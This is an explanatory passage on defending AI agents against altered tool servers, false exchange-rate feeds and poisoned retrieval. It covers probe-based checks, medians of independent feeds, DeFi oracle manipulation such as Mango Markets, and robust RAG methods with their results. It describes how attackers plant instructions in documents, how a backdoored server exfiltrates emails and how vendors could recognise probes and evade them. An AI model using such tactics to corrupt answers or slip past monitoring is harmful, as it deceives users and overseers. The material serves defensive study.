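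For γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, ten candidates require more than (2/0.09) × ln 400 ≈ 133.1 probes each, so 134. A hundred candidates require more than (2/0.09) × ln 4,000 ≈ 184.3 each, so 185. Extra impostors therefore add few probes per tool, although the total number of calls rises from 1,340 to 18,500. Halving the margin γ to 0.15 raises the ten-candidate figure from 134 to 533 probes per tool.

After a rug pull, the only candidate is usually the altered server under its old name, so ProbeID compares the average score with a threshold. For a tool whose answers never vary, with δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.24 with 32 probes and 0.06 with 512. In one test, researchers altered tools on one input in twenty, and ProbeID failed to detect the change in 14 of 22 cases, even when it used every recorded probe.

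The conversion tool's answers shouldn't vary at all, so the company could be stricter and reject the tool after a single mismatch. If a tool is wrong on a share φ of inputs, m random probes find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − φ)^m. With 32 probes, this probability is 81% for a tool that is wrong on 5% of inputs, but only 3% for one that is wrong on 0.1%.

### A test with altered servers

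Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on an agent doing 16 tasks from a public benchmark. The tasks used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced these with altered servers that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. They repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to see which values had been wrong. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

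| Check | Probe calls | Wrong answers received | Tainted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 |
| Partial differences, up to 512 probes per tool | 126,428 | 20 | 9 of 16 |
| Exact match, up to 32 probes per tool | 8,412 | 22 | 8 of 16 |

The number of tainted tasks fell from 15 to 9 in each of the three runs of that comparison. The benchmark's scores did not reflect the damage. The agent completed every task with or without the altered servers, and the model that graded its work did not mark the tainted results down.

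Exact matching needed about a fifteenth as many probe calls as partial scoring. An altered conversion usually changes only one of several fields in a response, which partial scoring counts as a small difference but exact matching counts as a full mismatch. The researchers chose the exact-match setting after seeing earlier results and ran it only once, so the table is not evidence that exact matching protects more tasks.

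In both settings, the wrong answers that got through came from the same two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored. The probes used matrices that nobody had stored, so the genuine and altered servers both replied that no such matrix existed. The other tool converts batches of units. The program could generate only seven different probes for it, and none tested the altered conversions, so repeating them more often would not have helped.

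Probes also miss harm that leaves the response unchanged. The postmark-mcp backdoor copied each email to its developer and returned the usual confirmation, so it would have passed every probe. A tool that already returns false answers when the company approves it also passes, because the company records those answers as correct.

A vendor that recognises the probes can evade them, as with audits of hosted models. Choosing the sample in secret makes this harder, but repeated checks gradually reveal the whole set. The company should therefore send probes from its usual account, mixed with ordinary calls, and keep some in reserve.

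Some tools are unsafe to probe. Probing a payment tool, for example, could make a payment. Chen and colleagues probe only read-only tools and sandboxes they can reset. A remote vendor might offer a test mode, but the company would have to trust that the test mode runs the same code as the real service.

### Five exchange rates

Probes don't suit the exchange-rate feed, because today's rate should differ from the recorded one. The company needs another source for the rate. The ToxicBench experiments showed that a check that reaches the same false data leads to the same wrong answer, so querying the same feed twice isn't enough.

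Suppose the company reads five feeds, and three return 1.099, 1.100 and 1.101 while two return a false 1.21. The mean is 1.144, which would add $2,200 to the payment. The median, or middle value, is 1.101, which adds only $50. Two false feeds can't push the median outside the range of the three accurate ones, however extreme their figures are. If three of the five returned 1.21, the median would be 1.21. In general, a median of 2f + 1 sources withstands up to f false ones.

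When every feed is honest, the median is slightly less accurate than the mean. With five feeds and normally distributed errors, its typical error is about 20% larger. *From Means to Medians* (2025) uses a theoretical model of benchmark design to explain why traditional finance mostly uses means, while decentralised finance (DeFi), where blockchain programs provide financial services, mostly uses medians.

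The number of independent origins matters more than the number of feeds. If each of the five feeds is wrong on 1% of days, independently of the others, at least three are wrong together on about one day in 100,000. But three of the vendors might buy their rates from the same upstream supplier, which is wrong on 1% of days. On those days all three pass on the same false rate in good faith, and it becomes the median. The company then gets a false rate one day in 100, a thousand times as often.

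Agreement between feeds that share a source can be mistaken for confirmation. The company should ask each vendor where its rates come from, preferably with a contractual right to check. It can also look for feeds that always match to the last digit or fail at the same moment.

### Price oracles and Mango Markets

DeFi lending services have used combined price feeds for years. A customer deposits one cryptocurrency as collateral to borrow another, and a price oracle supplies the lending program with the collateral's value. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) describes how Chainlink's price feeds work. Several computers, called nodes, monitor prices outside the blockchain and submit a combined price whenever it has moved by more than a set threshold or a set time has passed. Oracles commonly use the median to exclude outliers.

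The nodes may be less independent than their number suggests. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) examined the Chainlink feeds involved in forced sales of collateral on the lending service Aave on 10 October 2025. On some feeds, the nodes reported identical values so often that they seemed to be using the same or heavily overlapping sources. This is indirect evidence, since separate sources can also agree when a market is quiet. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) warns that nodes that are decentralised on paper can fail to be so in practice if they share exchange data or cloud infrastructure.

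DeFi services lost over $400 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

The best-known case that year was at Mango Markets, a trading and lending service. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg put about $10 million into two Mango accounts and used them to take opposite sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, the service's own token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that Mango's oracles followed. Few people traded the token, so its price rose more than tenfold within an hour. This made the winning side of the bet worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Eisenberg borrowed against it and withdrew about $110 million of other customers' money.

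The oracles had reported the exchange prices accurately, and Mango's team said afterwards that the oracles had worked as they should. Taking the median of several exchanges could not have prevented the loss, because Eisenberg was buying on several at once. People were paying the reported price, but only for small amounts. Mango's program used that price to value a huge position that nobody could have sold for that much.

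A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024, but a judge threw out the convictions the following year. *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Venable, explains that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The court also found no material misrepresentation to support the wire fraud charge.

The euro-dollar market is too large for anyone to move it for the sake of one invoice, so extra feeds protect the payments company better than they could have protected Mango. An agent that trades obscure assets also needs a limit on the size of each trade. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* recommends that a lending program let customers borrow less when the price is uncertain, instead of relying on a single figure.

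### Retrieved documents

Search results are text, so the agent can't take their median. Several research groups have developed alternative methods that stop a few planted documents from deciding the answer. The names of these methods often include RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different small group of documents. A program counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, and the model writes its final answer from the frequent keywords alone. A planted document can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

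This makes a mathematical guarantee possible. With no attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, as long as they planted no more than a fixed number of documents (one in ten in the main tests). The 38% is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

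Reducing documents to keywords loses information, which matters most for long answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, avoid this by selecting whole documents. The model answers from each document separately, and another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers are consistent, using search rank to break ties, and the model writes the final answer from that set. With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and ten documents per question, the methods compared as follows:

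| Method | General questions, no attack | General questions, top document malicious | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, top document malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

Even without an attack, RobustRAG lost about six percentage points on general questions and 20 points on biographies, which are scored out of 100, while ReliabilityRAG lost about one or less. The malicious documents in these tests contained instructions to the model, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false facts.

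The ReliabilityRAG proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, provided the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes. Under these conditions, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method would withstand any attack on fewer than half of them.

Other methods compare numerical representations of the documents. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate model, then discard documents whose effects are far from those of the majority. They prove that this removes every planted document if fewer than half are planted and the planted ones affect that model differently enough from the rest. A deployer can't confirm the second condition on live search results without knowing which documents are false.

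*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of documents and chooses one near the centre of the majority. Its guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be clean. For example, ten documents make 45 pairs. If two documents are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean. In a test with 20% of the documents planted, 1% of attacks succeeded and accuracy was 71%. The guarantee limits how far planted text can shift the combined representation, but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Tan and colleagues say their method doesn't need honest and planted documents to be clearly separated, but a later step in their argument assumes they are.

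All of these methods work only if the honest documents that contain the answer outnumber the malicious ones. If only one genuine page gives the German supplier's new account number, a single false notice would produce a tie. Paid campaigns can also create a false majority, as in the road-bike example from GEOHunter.

*ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of repetition in product reviews. It extracts specific claims, for example about battery life, merges those that mean the same thing and drops general praise, so fifty reviews that make the same claim count no more than one. But it doesn't check whether the claim is true, and it also discards the extra support that fifty independent buyers would provide.

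### When a defence introduces errors

A count of blocked attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. In one test, with 100 questions and one planted passage for each, a defence called TrustRAG removed the attacker's claim from 20 answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the number of answers containing it stayed at 60.

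The researchers then read those 40 pairs of answers. In 16 of the 20 removals, the defence had stopped the model from endorsing the false claim. The model endorsed the claim in only 6 of the 20 new appearances, and questioned or rejected it in the other 14. TrustRAG therefore helped, although it also caused some new errors.

A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 35% to 61%, as judged by a language model.

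Dahal and Xiong also tested an alarm that looks for unusual patterns in the search engine's relevance scores. They set its false alarm rate to about 1%. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's claim. With five passages, it caught none, probably because the planted passages filled the results and no longer stood out.

### Checks on each new figure

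Other checks can run on every tool result, because an ordinary program can make them much faster than a model can answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for unexpected fields, wrong data types and overlong text, and logging where each retrieved document came from and how old it is. It is a position paper and reports no measurements.

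A range test rejects implausible values. Comparing the feed with the bank's current rate allows a narrower limit than the earlier 2% a day, because two sources should differ less at the same moment than one source does from day to day. A limit of 0.2% would reject 1.11 as well as 1.21.

A freshness limit rejects data older than a set age. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) pairs 164,002 cryptocurrency prices from an oracle called Pyth with prices from the exchange OKX at the same moments. Older oracle prices tended to be further from the exchange's, but the correlation was only about 0.28. In a straight-line fit, age therefore explains less than a tenth of the variation in the gap between the two prices, and a fresh price can still be wrong.

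The right age limit depends on when the feed updates. If the exchange-rate feed updates only when the rate has moved by 0.5% or an hour has passed, a 50-minute-old rate is normal, but it could be wrong by almost 0.5%, or about $275 on this invoice.

Small, persistent errors pass all of these tests. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, can reveal them over time. The company records the daily difference between the feed and the bank's rate and calculates the standard deviation of these differences. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a difference is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the differences are normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 days.

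Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 cents and the feed starts adding 0.1 cents to every rate, which costs $50 per €50,000 invoice. The simple chart would take 44 days on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart is faster because it adds up small differences:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.5)

Here xₜ is the difference on day t, in standard deviations above normal, and the chart raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds 5. It would take about 10 days to detect the same error and would raise a false alarm about once in 930 days. Extreme days are more common in real market data than in a normal distribution, so either chart would raise false alarms more often.

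### When to hold a payment

Comparing two sources can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the company has only its feed and its bank's rate, it can hold any payment for which the two differ by more than 0.2% and ask a person to investigate. With five independent feeds, the agent can use the median and carry on when one or two are wrong. An ordinary program should compare the rates and hold the payment, because a model might accept a plausible explanation for the difference.

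Holding payments creates a new weakness, because anyone who can falsify one of two sources can stop every payment, even if they can't redirect any money. A delay is tolerable for an invoice due in two weeks, but not for a trading agent that has to act within seconds. The company can limit the disruption by holding only actions that are hard to reverse and letting the agent continue its other work.

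### What the checks cost

Probing 200 tools a day with 32 probes each takes 6,400 calls. At a cent a call, that would cost $64 a day, while running all 512 probes on each tool would cost $1,024. A full check can also take minutes on a slow remote tool. Chen and colleagues tested a version that stops as soon as the result is clear. With exact matching, it rejected altered tools after an average of 12.5 probes, excluding the two whose changes no probe could reach. It needed up to 128 probes to accept nearly all the genuine tools.

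For ten documents, ReliabilityRAG calls the model eleven times instead of once and makes up to 45 comparisons between answers. The first ten calls can run at the same time, so the delay grows less than the amount of computation. RAGSentinel runs its separate model eleven times but calls the main one only once. For exchange rates, the company can query all five feeds at once, so it waits only for the slowest feed or until a fixed time limit.

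### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company checks 200 tools every day, each check of an unchanged tool has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and there is one harmful change per 1,000 tool-days. On an average day there are 0.2 harmful changes and about 2 false alarms. Even if the checks catch every harmful change, the share of alarms that are real is

0.2 / (0.2 + 2) ≈ 0.09

or about one in eleven. Staff who have just investigated ten false alarms may not look very carefully at the next one.

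The true share could be much lower, because this example assumes 73 harmful changes a year. If each tool instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful change per year, the company would get about 730 false alarms a year and one real alarm every five years.

ProbeID refused no genuine tool in 269 checks during the agent test. Even if those checks were independent, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. A company with hundreds of tools would need a much longer trial before relying on a lower rate.

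Repeating a failed check helps when false alarms are due to chance. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only one unchanged tool in 10,000 fails both, and about ten in eleven alarms are real. But repetition can't filter out legitimate updates, because an updated tool gives its new answer every time. When Chen and colleagues applied a 32-probe check to the last round of their census, it rejected 4 of the 59 tools. One had timed out, and the other three had changed, with no sign of malice. After a change like this, the company has to review it and record new answers before the agent can use the tool again.
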